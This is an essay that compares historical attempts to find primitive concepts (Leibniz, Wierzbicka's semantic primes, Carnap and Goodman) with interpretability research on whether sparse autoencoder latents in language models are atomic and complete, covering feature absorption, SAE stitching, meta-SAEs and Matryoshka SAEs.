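In one of Leibniz's few examples, "wise" is +20 −21 and "pious" is +10 −3. Every wise person is pious, because 10 divides 20 and 3 divides 21, but some pious people are not wise, because 20 does not divide 10. The pairs also solve the problem of the man and the stone. Let 7 stand for "mineral", and use these numbers:

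| Concept | Includes | Excludes |
|---|---|---|
| animal | 2 | 7 |
| man | 6 | 7 |
| stone | 7 | 2 |

Every man is an animal, because 2 divides 6 and 7 divides 7. No man is a stone, because 6 and 2 have a common factor, which means that "man" includes something that "stone" excludes.

The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz showed in 1951 that this system accepts all the traditionally valid syllogisms and no others. However, it has no good way to form a negative concept such as "non-man". The obvious method is to swap the concept's two numbers, which makes "non-animal" +7 −2 and "non-man" +7 −6. If every man is an animal, every non-animal should be a non-man, but this would require 6 to divide 2. Leibniz's last manuscript on the subject ends with an example of this kind, and Glashoff suspects that the difficulty may have led Leibniz to abandon the project. Later logicians have proposed repairs,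 which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a solution. Glashoff objects that one of them, by Sotirov, leaves only finitely many numbers that matter, whereas Leibniz wanted infinitely many.

In an SAE code, as in Leibniz's single numbers, the absence of a concept does not show whether the concept was denied or just left out. A zero for "yellow" could mean that a text says a shovel is not yellow or that it never mentions the shovel's colour, so another latent has to record the denial.

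Leibniz also lacked the true primitives. He didn't need them to test an inference, because he counted an inference as valid only if every assignment of numbers that made the premises true also made the conclusion true. But to calculate whether a particular statement was true, he needed the right numbers, and Glashoff points out that he never gave a general method for finding them. In his essay on the general characteristic, Leibniz admitted that the connections among things make it very hard to find the numbers for a few things on their own, so he proceeded as though the numbers were already known. He also thought that a few selected people could finish the job in five years. He was more cautious in *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth, and Ideas* (1684), which left open whether people could ever analyse concepts down to irreducible ones. In a 1706 letter, he doubted that he would ever be in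 a position to carry out the project.

René Descartes had raised this problem in a letter of 1629. He thought a language of simple concepts was possible in principle but required "the true philosophy" first. Leibniz answered in a note on a copy of the letter that the language needed the first principles of that philosophy but could be built before the philosophy was complete, since the language and the sciences could improve together.

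The arithmetic gives Leibniz's answer some support. Suppose "animal" turns out to be a combination of "living" (11) and "sentient" (13). Replacing the factor 2 with 11 × 13 = 143 changes "man" from 6 to 429, which is divisible by 143, so every man is still an animal. Provisional primitives can therefore be useful, and refining them later can preserve earlier results. But correct results do not show that the primitives are atomic, because the calculation also worked when "animal" was a single prime.

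### Semantic primes

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka returned to Leibniz's search for primitive concepts in *Semantic Primitives* (1972). She looked for them among the meanings of ordinary words, whereas Carnap had tried to build concepts from moments of experience. She later developed her programme with Cliff Goddard. It is called the Natural Semantic Metalanguage (NSM), and its primitives are called semantic primes.

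Her first list had 14 primes: "I", "you", "someone", "something", "world", "this", "want", "not want", "think of", "say", "imagine", "feel", "part" and "become". The list had grown to more than 50 by the mid-1990s and now has about 65, including "good", "bad", "know", "do", "happen", "because", "before" and "after".

A prime has to pass two main tests. First, nobody can define it in simpler words without the definition becoming circular. "Want" seems to pass, since "desire" and "wish" are no simpler and are hard to explain without "want". Second, every language can express it, with a word, part of a word or a fixed phrase. Supporters also claim that primes combine in the same basic ways everywhere, so that every language has an equivalent of "I want to do this".

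NSM defines all other words by paraphrases made of primes, called explications. *Semantic Primes as Explanans for Emotion in Large Language Models* (2026) gives roughly this explication of "guilt":

| Clause | Primes |
|---|---|
| I did something bad | I, do, something, bad |
| I feel bad because of this | I, feel, bad, because, this |
| I do not want this to have happened | I, not, want, this, happen |

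The primes combine by a simple grammar, which can record who did what. If someone else did the bad thing and I feel bad because of it, the description moves from guilt towards anger. Without this grammar, a list of primes containing both "I" and "someone" would not show who did the bad thing, just as a sum of directions does not show who loves whom.

The list's history is a reason for caution about claims that its primes are atomic and that the list is complete. "World", "imagine" and "become" are no longer primes, so some concepts that looked indefinable in 1972 turned out not to be. The list has also grown fourfold, so the original set was far from complete. Supporters can reasonably answer that their work is empirical and that they should revise the list when explications fail. The list has changed much less in recent years, though that could also be because researchers have grown used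 to working with it.

Other critics dispute that primes are universal. Jürgen Bohnemeyer, for instance, argued that Yucatec Maya lacks equivalents of "before" and "after". NSM researchers generally reply to such cases that an expression can count as a prime's equivalent even if it has other meanings, and that a language may use different expressions for the same prime in different contexts, as English does with "I" and "me". Both allowances are sensible, but they make it harder to say what would prove that a language lacked a prime.

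The explications are also open to dispute. The one for "guilt" seems to fit "remorse" equally well. An NSM researcher could add a clause to separate them, but no mechanical procedure determines when an explication is finished. Some critics object that translating words into other words does not explain how language relates to the world. Supporters reply that definitions have to stop somewhere, and that people also need ordinary words to learn what the symbols of a formal theory mean. This is a good defence of having undefined terms, but it does not show that only one set of them is acceptable.

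### Semantic primes in language models

The 2026 study just mentioned looked for semantic primes in four models with between about 1 and 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B). The aim was to test whether primes explain a model's processing of emotions better than emotion labels or appraisals do, rather than to confirm NSM. Appraisals are psychological ratings such as "unpleasantness" and "responsibility of the self".

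The first experiment tested whether activations carry information about 32 of the primes. The author built 11,902 pairs of sentences that differed in one prime, such as "The nurse wants to play the piano" and "The nurse played the piano", and trained linear probes to distinguish the two kinds of sentence. In Llama, the average accuracy on new sentence patterns was 0.91, compared with 0.62 from sentence length alone and 0.50 for a control probe trained on meaningless labels. Thirty of the 32 primes passed in all four models. The exceptions, "do" and "say", had the sentence pairs with the largest differences in length. As with Olah's probe for "red", these results do not show that the models use the primes as building blocks, or even that they represent the primes rather than words that often accompany them.

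The second experiment tested steering Llama toward guilt, anger, joy and sadness. The author added directions to the activations at layer 11 of 16 and measured how much the model's score for the target emotion rose. The prime recipe was a weighted sum of the directions for the main primes in the emotion's explication, which for guilt were "I", "do" and "bad".

| Direction added | Average rise in the target's score |
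|---|---|
| The emotion's own direction | 9.80 |
| Prime recipe | 3.73 |
| Best single prime | 3.62 |
| Several appraisals combined | 2.11 |
| Best single appraisal | 1.29 |
| Random concept | 0.02 |

*Semantic Primes as Explanans for Emotion in Large Language Models* emphasises that the prime recipe had almost three times the effect of the best appraisal. The recipe also affected other emotions less. But the best single prime did nearly as well as the whole recipe, so most of the effect did not depend on combining primes. The recipe also failed to transfer to Gemma-2-9B, where it raised the score by just 0.02, no better than a random direction. The results for OLMo were unusable because even the emotion's own direction did not steer the model properly.

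A more direct test of composition compared each emotion's direction with the 13 prime recipes. If an emotion is a sum of its primes, its direction should be closest to its own recipe. The correct recipe was among the three best matches 39 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent by chance, and a second version of the test gave a result exactly at chance. A classifier trained to recognise emotions from Llama's activations, described using only the 32 prime directions, reached an accuracy of 0.86, but using 32 random directions gave 0.82. The paper concludes that the prime directions are "not a privileged basis".

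The proposed explanation is that the model uses the primes in its middle layers to work out the emotion and then stops representing most of them. Of 18 primes tested at the later layer, only "feel" and "someone" were still detectable. That loss would explain why the sums fail there, but the explanation is incomplete because the study did not trace the steps from primes to emotion.

The models handled the explications well as text. Given an explication that never named the emotion, they picked the right one out of 13 with accuracies of 0.54 to 0.85, where chance is 0.08. With descriptions based on appraisals, their accuracies were 0.25 to 0.42. Removing an important prime also hurt performance more than removing a minor one. But a model that had learned what "guilt" means could recognise a good description of it without storing the concept as a combination of primes.

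A final experiment tested whether primes are atomic. Models had to restate words using simpler ones, and the measure was the proportion of words in each answer that were more frequent than the original. This was 0.50 to 0.73 for ordinary words, but 0.21 to 0.47 for primes. The result is weak evidence of atomicity, because primes such as "want" and "not" are already very common and few words are more frequent. Matching the comparison words to the primes in length and word class does not correct for this.

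### Features shared across human languages

The experiments on primes used English, so they did not test NSM's claim of universality. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports evidence on the related question of whether a model uses the same internal features in different languages. The announcement summarises work from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using circuit tracing, a method that links features into chains leading from the prompt to the output.

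The researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Each time, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active and triggered a feature for largeness, which the model then translated into the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Anthropic describes this as evidence that Claude "sometimes" uses a conceptual space common to different languages, and suggests that it may have a kind of universal "language of thought". Anthropic also acknowledges that circuit tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it finds may be artefacts of the method.

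Shared features could still be English concepts that the model uses as an intermediate step when it works in other languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tested this by training models on different mixtures of English and other languages. Cross-layer transcoders are relatives of SAEs that learn features for predicting what the MLP layers compute. Shared representations appeared even when the training data had no English or no dominant language, so they don't require English. Altering a small set of language features in the final layers could also change the output language, which fits the idea that the model computes much of the meaning before it selects the words. Other researchers have found that SAEs trained on Llama-3-8B and Aya-3-8B contain latents for grammatical concepts that respond across many languages.

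"Language of thought" is a stronger description than these results support. The phrase is best known from Jerry Fodor, who meant an inner language in which complex thoughts are built from parts according to a grammar. The example of "small" suggests that Claude combines an operation with a concept, and that it does so in more than one language, but it does not provide a list of primitives or a general grammar. Claude reached largeness through smallness and oppositeness, but how a model finds an answer need not define that answer, and NSM counts "big" and "small" as separate primes. A feature can also work across languages without representing a primitive concept. For example, a model could use the same feature for Paris in English, French and Chinese.

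## Carnap and Goodman on choosing primitives

Leibniz and Wierzbicka looked for the one correct list of primitive concepts, but Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, did not think there was one. In *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928), usually called the *Aufbau*, he tried to define every concept that science needs from a single starting point, but he held that others would also work and that the choice depends on the purpose. Nelson Goodman examined Carnap's system in *The Structure of Appearance* (1951). He described two ways its method of definition can fail and proposed a measure for comparing starting points.

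### Carnap's basis

A basis here is the set of things and relations that a system leaves undefined. Carnap's basic things were elementary experiences, each of which is everything one person experiences at one moment, including sights, sounds and moods. His only basic relation was remembered similarity, which holds between two experiences when the person recalls the earlier one as similar to the later one in some respect, for instance because both had a blue patch on the left of the visual field. An elementary experience can be as complex as a whole street scene, and is primitive only because the system does not define it.

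Carnap meant to use this basis to define first a person's own sensations, then physical objects, then other people's minds, and then cultural things such as religions. A definition had to pick out the same things as the original concept but did not have to preserve the concept's meaning.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aufbau* explains, Carnap wanted the order of definitions to follow the order in which people come to know things. We learn about a society's religion from what its members think and feel, and from their documents and buildings. We learn what other people feel from their voices and faces, and about physical objects by perceiving them. We know our own experiences without examining anything else first. Carnap chose whole moments of experience as his primitives, rather than single patches of colour, because he took Gestalt psychology, then recent, to show that people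 experience wholes before they pick out separate sensations.

Carnap deliberately did not treat his basis as the only possible one, and he would have chosen differently for other purposes. He thought a physical basis, such as subatomic particles or points of space-time, would be best for stating the laws of nature simply. Even for the study of knowledge, he accepted that people might one day detect their own mental states through brain processes, which would justify a different order of definitions. In his 1941 dissertation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), Goodman wrote that Carnap's basic elements are "a matter of choice" and that it is beside the point whether they really come first in knowledge.

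Carnap intended his system to be complete, but it fell short. To get from colours in the visual field to coloured objects in space, he proposed assigning colours to points of space-time by general rules, such as keeping changes of colour as slow as possible. W. V. O. Quine objected in 1951 that these rules guide the use of "quality *q* is at point *p*" without defining "is at" in terms of experiences. Carnap later concluded that explicit definitions from observable properties could not capture dispositions, such as solubility in water.

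### Quasi-analysis

Elementary experiences have no parts within the system, so Carnap could not define "red" as something that certain experiences contain. He had to recover such properties from similarity alone, by a method he called quasi-analysis. He worked it out in a manuscript he finished in January 1923, according to Del Sordo and Mormann's *The significance of Quasizerlegung for Carnap's Aufbau and scientific philosophy in general*. An English translation appeared in 2022 as *Quasi-analysis*.

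The method starts with a list of the pairs of things that are similar in at least one respect. The list does not record which respect. Carnap then looks for every group $X$ that meets two conditions, where $x\,S\,y$ means that $x$ and $y$ are similar:

$$\text{(i)}\;\; x\,S\,y \text{ for all } x,y\in X \qquad\qquad \text{(ii)}\;\; \text{no } z\notin X \text{ is similar to every member of } X$$

Carnap called a group a similarity circle if any two of its members are similar and nothing outside the group is similar to all of them. He treated each circle as a property that its members share.

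The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Goodman illustrates the method with six painted bars. Two bars count as similar if they share a colour.

| Bar | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | green, black | green, black | green, black |
| B | black | black | black |
| C | black, red | black, red | black, red |
| D | red | red | red |
| E | green | **black, green** | green |
| F | green, black, red | green, black, red | **green, red** |

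In set 1 the similar pairs are AB, AC, AE, AF, BC, BF, CD, CF, DF and EF. Someone who had only this list would find three similarity circles: {A, B, C, F}, {A, E, F} and {C, D, F}. These are exactly the black bars, the green bars and the red bars.

### Companionship

Set 2 differs from set 1 only in that bar E now has some black on it, so every green bar is also partly black. A, E and F are still similar to one another, but B and C are now similar to all three because of the black. The green bars therefore no longer form a circle of their own. Quasi-analysis finds {A, B, C, E, F}, the black bars, and {C, D, F}, the red bars, but misses green. Goodman called this the constant companionship difficulty. No method could recover green from the list of similar pairs, because the list would be the same if none of the bars had any green on them.

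Carnap knew about this problem in 1923. His manuscript applies the method to 12 notes and chords, which count as similar if they share a tone. The tone *e* occurs in three chords (*c-e*, *c-e-g* and *c-e-a*), always with *c*. Quasi-analysis recovers the tones *a*, *c*, *d*, *f* and *g*, but not *e*, so the chord *c-e* gets the same description as the single note *c*.

He accepted the loss because of the conditions he had set for a good analysis:

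- Similar things share at least one recovered property.
- Dissimilar things share none.
- Things that are similar to exactly the same others have exactly the same recovered properties.
- No recovered property is superfluous, meaning that it could be removed without breaking another condition.

Carnap called property A a companion of property B if everything that has A also has B. He proved that a companion can never meet the last condition, because B already accounts for every similarity that A would explain.

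This is a minor limitation for tones but would be a serious one for ordinary concepts. "Dachshund" is a companion of "dog" because every dachshund is a dog, and in general S is a companion of P whenever Leibniz's "Every S is P" is true. A method that excludes companions could never recover both "dog" and a concept for a kind of dog.

### Imperfect community

In set 3, bar E is again only green, and bar F no longer has any black. Quasi-analysis correctly finds the black bars {A, B, C}, the green bars {A, E, F} and the red bars {C, D, F}. It also finds {A, C, F}. A and C share black, C and F share red, and A and F share green, but no colour belongs to all three. Goodman called this the difficulty of imperfect community.

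Carnap's condition against superfluous properties correctly rules out the group {A, C, F}, because each pair within it already shares a real colour. He applied the condition the same way to his chords, where any two of *d-f-a*, *f-a*, *c-e-a* and *c-f* share a tone but no tone belongs to all four. The two-part definition of a similarity circle does not include this condition, so it admits such groups.

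Economy does not solve the problem in general, however. If A, C and F each had an extra blue stripe, {A, C, F} would be a real colour class, but the list of similar pairs would not change, so the condition would still remove the group. The method does even worse with three bars coloured blue-red, red-green and blue-green. Each is similar to the other two, so all three form a single circle. Quasi-analysis yields one property shared by all three, although they have no colour in common, and recovers none of the real colours. Carnap's manuscript gives this pattern as an example of what his third condition forbids. The condition requires all three bars to have the same description, since each is similar to exactly the same items as the others.

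When several sets of properties meet all four conditions, Carnap would choose the smallest. If several tied for smallest, he thought the choice between them did not matter unless something outside the method decided it.

### Defences of quasi-analysis

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* reports two replies that Carnap gave in the *Aufbau*. He argued that the difficulties would not arise for someone with enough experiences of enough different kinds. He also thought that in the unlucky cases where they did arise, the person's actual thinking would go wrong too.

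His second reply is reasonable for companionship, because someone who had only seen green next to black might well not think of green as a separate colour. It is less convincing for imperfect community, because someone looking at a blue-red, a red-green and a blue-green bar would not conclude that all three shared a colour.

Hannes Leitgeb tested the first reply mathematically in *A New Analysis of Quasianalysis* (2007). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his theorems suggest that even people with realistic experiences would probably run into imperfect community. The theorems also show that the method works when similarity has the right structure. Bertrand Russell had proposed defining a moment of time as a largest possible group of events that all overlap one another. Imperfect community can't occur here, as it can with colours, if each event is a single unbroken stretch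 of time. The last event to start must begin before any of the others has ended, because it overlaps them all, so there is a moment when all of them are happening.

In 2011 Leitgeb argued that all of Goodman's and Quine's objections can be overcome if the system only has to preserve the empirical content of science, a weaker aim than defining every scientific concept. His repairs include a different basis of experiences. *A diagrammatic reconstruction of Carnap's quasianalysis* (Toader, 2004) also rejects Goodman's interpretation and rebuilds the method with diagrams. Thomas Mormann regards the failures as an example of a familiar problem in science: the same data fit more than one theory. The bars support his reading, since the same list of pairs fits set 2 with or without the green paint. Any repair then has to add information to the list or require the method to do less.

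### Comparing bases by simplicity

Goodman's own system instead takes qualities as its basic elements, such as colours, places in the visual field and moments. Its basic relation is togetherness. A momentary spot of colour is the sum of a colour, a place and a moment that occur together. Because colours are part of the basis, the system does not have to recover them, and the companionship problem does not arise. But Goodman did not claim that his basis was the true one either, so he had to compare it with its rivals on other grounds.

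Goodman proposed choosing primitives by their simplicity. *On Nelson Goodman's final formulae for Primary Complexity* (2013) explains that for Goodman, to systematise a subject is to simplify its basis. His measure gives each undefined predicate a number that depends on its logical form. A one-place predicate such as "is red" has the value 1. If a two-place predicate can hold between a thing and itself, Goodman counts that possibility separately. For example, he treats "likes" as a relation between different people plus the one-place predicate "likes oneself", so its value is that of the relation plus 1. "Is a parent of" needs no such addition, because nobody is their own parent. By this standard Carnap's basis is very simple, because it has a single two-place relation that never holds between an experience and itself.

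A measure of logical form does not distinguish sensible predicates from odd ones. Goodman's best-known example is "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. "Bleen" is the same with the colours exchanged. "Grue" and "bleen" can be defined from "green" and "blue", or the other way round, and the definitions have the same form. All four predicates have one place, so each has the value 1. Every green emerald examined before that date is also grue, but the two descriptions lead to conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined later.

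Goodman preferred "green" to "grue" because people have used "green" in far more of their past predictions. He called this entrenchment. Entrenchment depends on the history of a language, so it gives little help with a newly learned set of units.

### Companions among activations

None of these works compares quasi-analysis with SAEs, so the comparison here rests on arithmetic. An SAE trains on the activations themselves, which contain more information than a list of similar pairs, so imperfect community is less of a threat. Suppose that black, green and red have orthogonal unit directions, and that each activation is the sum of the directions for the colours present. A single latent pointing midway between the three directions would leave a third of the squared length of every two-coloured activation unexplained, which would raise the reconstruction error.

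Companionship is harder to avoid. Let black be (1, 0) and green be (0, 1). Some activations contain only black, which gives (1, 0), and others contain both, which gives (1, 1). Green never occurs alone. Two dictionaries reconstruct these activations perfectly, so only the L1 penalty separates them. With $\lambda$ = 0.2, the comparison is:

| Dictionary | Code for black alone | Code for black and green | Penalty for black and green |
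|---|---|---|---|
| Black (1, 0) and green (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.40 |
| Black (1, 0) and a mixture (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 0.28 |

The dictionary with the mixture has the lower loss. A TopK SAE with one active latent would also need the mixture, but with two it would do equally well with either dictionary.

Quasi-analysis loses green completely, but the SAE keeps a trace of it, since the mixed latent is active exactly when green is present. That latent's direction is as much black as green, however, and the black latent is inactive on these activations even though they contain black. Removing the mixed latent to remove green would therefore remove the black as well. Both methods favor economy, which gives no reason to list green separately when green always comes with black.

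The more varied experience that Carnap appeals to would only partly help an SAE. If green sometimes occurred alone, the dictionary of black and the mixture could no longer reconstruct every activation, because it would need a negative value to produce (0, 1). But a larger dictionary could contain black, green and the mixture, and the penalty would still be lower with the mixture whenever both colours were present. For "dachshund" and "dog", more varied text cannot supply the missing case, a dachshund that is not a dog, because no such dachshund exists.

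## Whether learned latents are primitive and complete

Training favoured the mixture of black and green because green never occurred without black. But a sparsity penalty can also favour compounds of features that do occur separately. These compounds are not atomic, and they can take up latents that a complete dictionary would need for other features.

### Why sparsity favours compounds

Let "red" be the direction (1, 0) and "triangle" the direction (0, 1). As with black and green, the penalty for a red triangle is $2\lambda$ with separate latents but only $\sqrt{2}\lambda$, or about $1.41\lambda$, with one compound latent. In general, the penalty for $k$ orthogonal features of unit strength is $k\lambda$ with separate latents and $\sqrt{k}\lambda$ with one compound latent.

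The compound latent lowers the sparsity penalty even when the strengths differ. With separate latents, the activation (1, 0.5) has a penalty of 1.5. With the compound latent at 0.71 and the red latent at 0.5, the penalty is 1.21 and the reconstruction is still exact.

As with Olah's coloured shapes, representing $n$ colours and $m$ shapes takes $n \times m$ compound latents but only $n + m$ separate ones. With 20 of each, that is 400 latents compared with 40. If an SAE with only 40 latents used them for compounds, it would miss most of the combinations, and the extra reconstruction error would outweigh the gain in sparsity. An SAE with 400 latents has room for every compound. Widening a dictionary to make it complete therefore also makes room for compounds.

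Latents for compounds can also displace latents for rare features, as Demian Till argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* (2024). Suppose a network has three features, the first two often occur together, and the SAE has three latents. It can use one latent for the first feature alone, one for the second alone and one for the pair, which leaves none for the third. With $\lambda$ = 0.2 and exact reconstructions, the pair's latent lowers the loss by 0.2 × 0.59, or about 0.12, whenever the pair occurs. Omitting the third feature adds a squared error of 1 whenever that feature occurs, but removes the 0.2 penalty on its latent. Omitting it therefore gives a lower loss if the pair is more than about seven times as common as the third feature. A fourth latent could represent the third feature, but Till points out that the SAE might instead use it for another mixture of the first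 two, in different proportions.

### Composed features in toy models

In 2024, researchers tested this prediction on a tiny network whose features they had chosen. Every input combined one of two "colours" with one of two "shapes". The network compressed these four features into two dimensions, with the colours pointing in opposite directions along one axis and the shapes along the other. The researchers then trained SAEs on the compressed activations. Most learned diagonal directions, each representing a pair such as "red triangle".

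This happened both when the two features in an input always had equal strength and when their strengths varied independently. Adding a penalty on similar directions, which Till had proposed as a remedy, did not help. When three-quarters of the inputs contained only one feature, the SAEs found the separate features more often, but still not reliably.

Readers of the study objected that an SAE receives only points in a plane, and that those points contain no information about which axes the experimenters had in mind. This is correct for the version with equal strengths, where all the points lie on the two diagonals and the diagonals are therefore the more natural description. The study's lead author accepted the criticism.

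The objection is weaker when the strengths vary independently. The points then roughly fill a square, and a point's position along the colour axis gives no information about its position along the shape axis, whereas a point near the end of one diagonal must be near the middle of the other. This difference is evidence for the experimenters' axes, but the L1 penalty does not use it. For points spread evenly over a square from −1 to 1 on each axis, the average penalty is 1.00 with latents along the axes and 0.94 with latents along the diagonals.

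### Stitching SAEs of different sizes

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with one another. They trained eight on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Their method, SAE stitching, inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent is a novel latent, which supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, it is a reconstruction latent. The smaller SAE already covered its information, so the stitched SAE includes that information twice. They can swap a reconstruction latent for its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

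Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted the latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A latent counted as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. This rule predicted fairly well whether adding a latent would help. For two SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, the best threshold was 0.4, so the threshold has to be set separately for each model.

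Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43 per cent) had no close match in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts have a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding these 657 latents to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10 per cent. Between two SAEs of the same size, 94 per cent of latents had a close match, so most of the unmatched latents seem to come from the larger size.

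Stitching shows that the smaller SAEs are incomplete. It cannot show this for the largest SAE because there is no larger one to take latents from. But reconstruction error fell with every doubling in size, from 2.72 for the smallest SAE to 1.21 and 1.14 for the two largest, with no sign that the decline would stop. However, a novel latent may not be a feature that GPT-2 uses, since the test measures only how well the SAE reconstructs activations.

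### Meta-SAEs

Some reconstruction latents closely matched several latents in the smaller SAE, as a "blue square" latent would match both "blue" and "square". To see whether such latents were compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions in one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. The meta-SAE learned 2,304 "meta-latents" and used about four, on average, to rebuild each direction.

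| Latent | Its meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, words starting with a capital E |
| Rugby | sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R |
| Android | mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

The meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. By comparison, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5 per cent of a random vector in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

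The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest equivalent from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstructions became only slightly worse. Many latents in large dictionaries therefore look like combinations of latents from small ones. Larger dictionaries are more complete but less atomic, so no size the researchers tried met both requirements.

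### Splitting and absorption

A wider dictionary can also lose general concepts when one feature implies another. In feature splitting, several narrow latents replace a broad one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with one latent for tokens starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a lowercase l. This split does little harm, because anyone who wants to detect both can find the two latents and combine them.

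How to interpret splitting is less clear. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for "the" in mathematical prose and, in a wider SAE, one latent for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that wider SAEs might be approaching a very fine-grained set of true features. Till thought it more likely that the narrow latents were compounds of "the", "mathematical prose" and a topic, so that the extra detail came from the SAE and not from the network.

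Feature absorption is more troublesome. In another SAE for Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 appears to mean "starts with S". It activates on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to forms of the word "short", activates instead. Its direction contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's does, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction.

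Chanin and colleagues checked whether the model uses the "starts with S" component of latent 1085's direction by asking it for the first letter of "short". Removing latent 1085 had a far larger effect than removing any other latent. After they took the "starts with S" component out of its direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore relies on the fact that "short" starts with S, even though the latent that seems to represent this fact does not activate.

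A short proof explains why training produces such gaps. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short", at right angles and of length one. The activation for "short" is $f_1 + f_2$. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the amount of absorption:

| Latent | Encoder row | Decoder direction | Value for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ | $1 - \delta$ |
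| "Short" | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ | 1 |

The reconstruction is exact whatever the value of $\delta$:

$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The sum of the two values is $2 - \delta$, so the penalty is lowest when $\delta$ is 1 and the general latent does not activate. In the proof, the second decoder direction can grow longer than one. If training holds its length at one, the sum is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls from 2 to about 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1, so the penalty still favors turning the general latent off.

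In Carnap's terms "short" is a companion of "starts with S", but here it is the general concept that suffers.

Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs with four latents on synthetic data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them, which shows that sparsity does not always produce compounds. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the more general feature. Some absorption remained even when the rarer feature occurred alone 5 per cent of the time. The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more in wider and sparser SAEs. A dictionary can therefore contain a latent for a concept and still miss many instances of it. This is a serious problem when using a latent to detect bias or deception, because its label does not show that it misses instances.

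The specific features can disappear instead. *HiPACE* (2026) also uses the word "absorption", but for cases where one latent for "fruit" replaces separate latents for "apple", "banana" and "pear". If $k$ kinds of fruit are active at once and each differs from the shared direction by a residual of size $\alpha$, the shared latent is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

Setting the error from leaving out $k$ residuals, $k\alpha^2$, equal to the penalty on $k-1$ extra latents gives the same threshold. With three fruits and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.375. A strong penalty can thus remove the particular concepts from a dictionary, while a weaker one leaves holes in the general concepts.

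### Training for more atomic latents

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to remove the incentive for absorption by changing the loss. A Matryoshka SAE contains several dictionaries, one inside another like Russian dolls. In their main experiment, on Gemma-2-2B, the smallest consisted of the first 2,048 latents, the next of the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Each dictionary has to rebuild the activation without help from the later latents, and training adds up the errors:

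$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. The full loss has another term that keeps latents from going permanently inactive. Suppose "starts with S" is one of the first 2,048 latents and "short" comes later. If the general latent did not activate on "short", the smallest dictionary could not supply the "starts with S" component, and its error would rise.

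The researchers compared this design with a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the average number of active latents across a batch of activations. With an average of 40 active latents, the results were:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed for each first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained in the activations | 72% | 70% |

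Meta-SAEs explained 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions of BatchTopK SAEs and 42 per cent in those of Matryoshka SAEs, so the Matryoshka latents had less structure in common. The Matryoshka SAEs took about 50 per cent longer to train.

This is a large improvement for a small loss of accuracy, but the absorption test covers only spelling. The nested loss also does not prevent absorption when the general and the specific latent are in the same group, and the last group contains more than half of the latents. On models trained only to play chess or Othello, where the rules of the game provide a list of features to look for, Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as other designs when few latents were active and slightly worse when many were.

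Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains a meta-SAE alongside the main SAE and penalises the main SAE for every decoder direction that the meta-SAE can easily rebuild, which discourages decomposable latents. On GPT-2 Large, a measure of how often latents activate together fell by 7.5 per cent, and an automatic interpretability score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, but reconstruction error rose by 9.3 per cent. Separate latents for "too hot" and "me too" replaced a single latent for the word "too", a distinction that a reader would also make. The strongest penalty, however, made latents activate together more often and raised the error by 13 to 20 per cent. Levinson suggests that it forced directions apart even where their similarity reflected real structure in the data.

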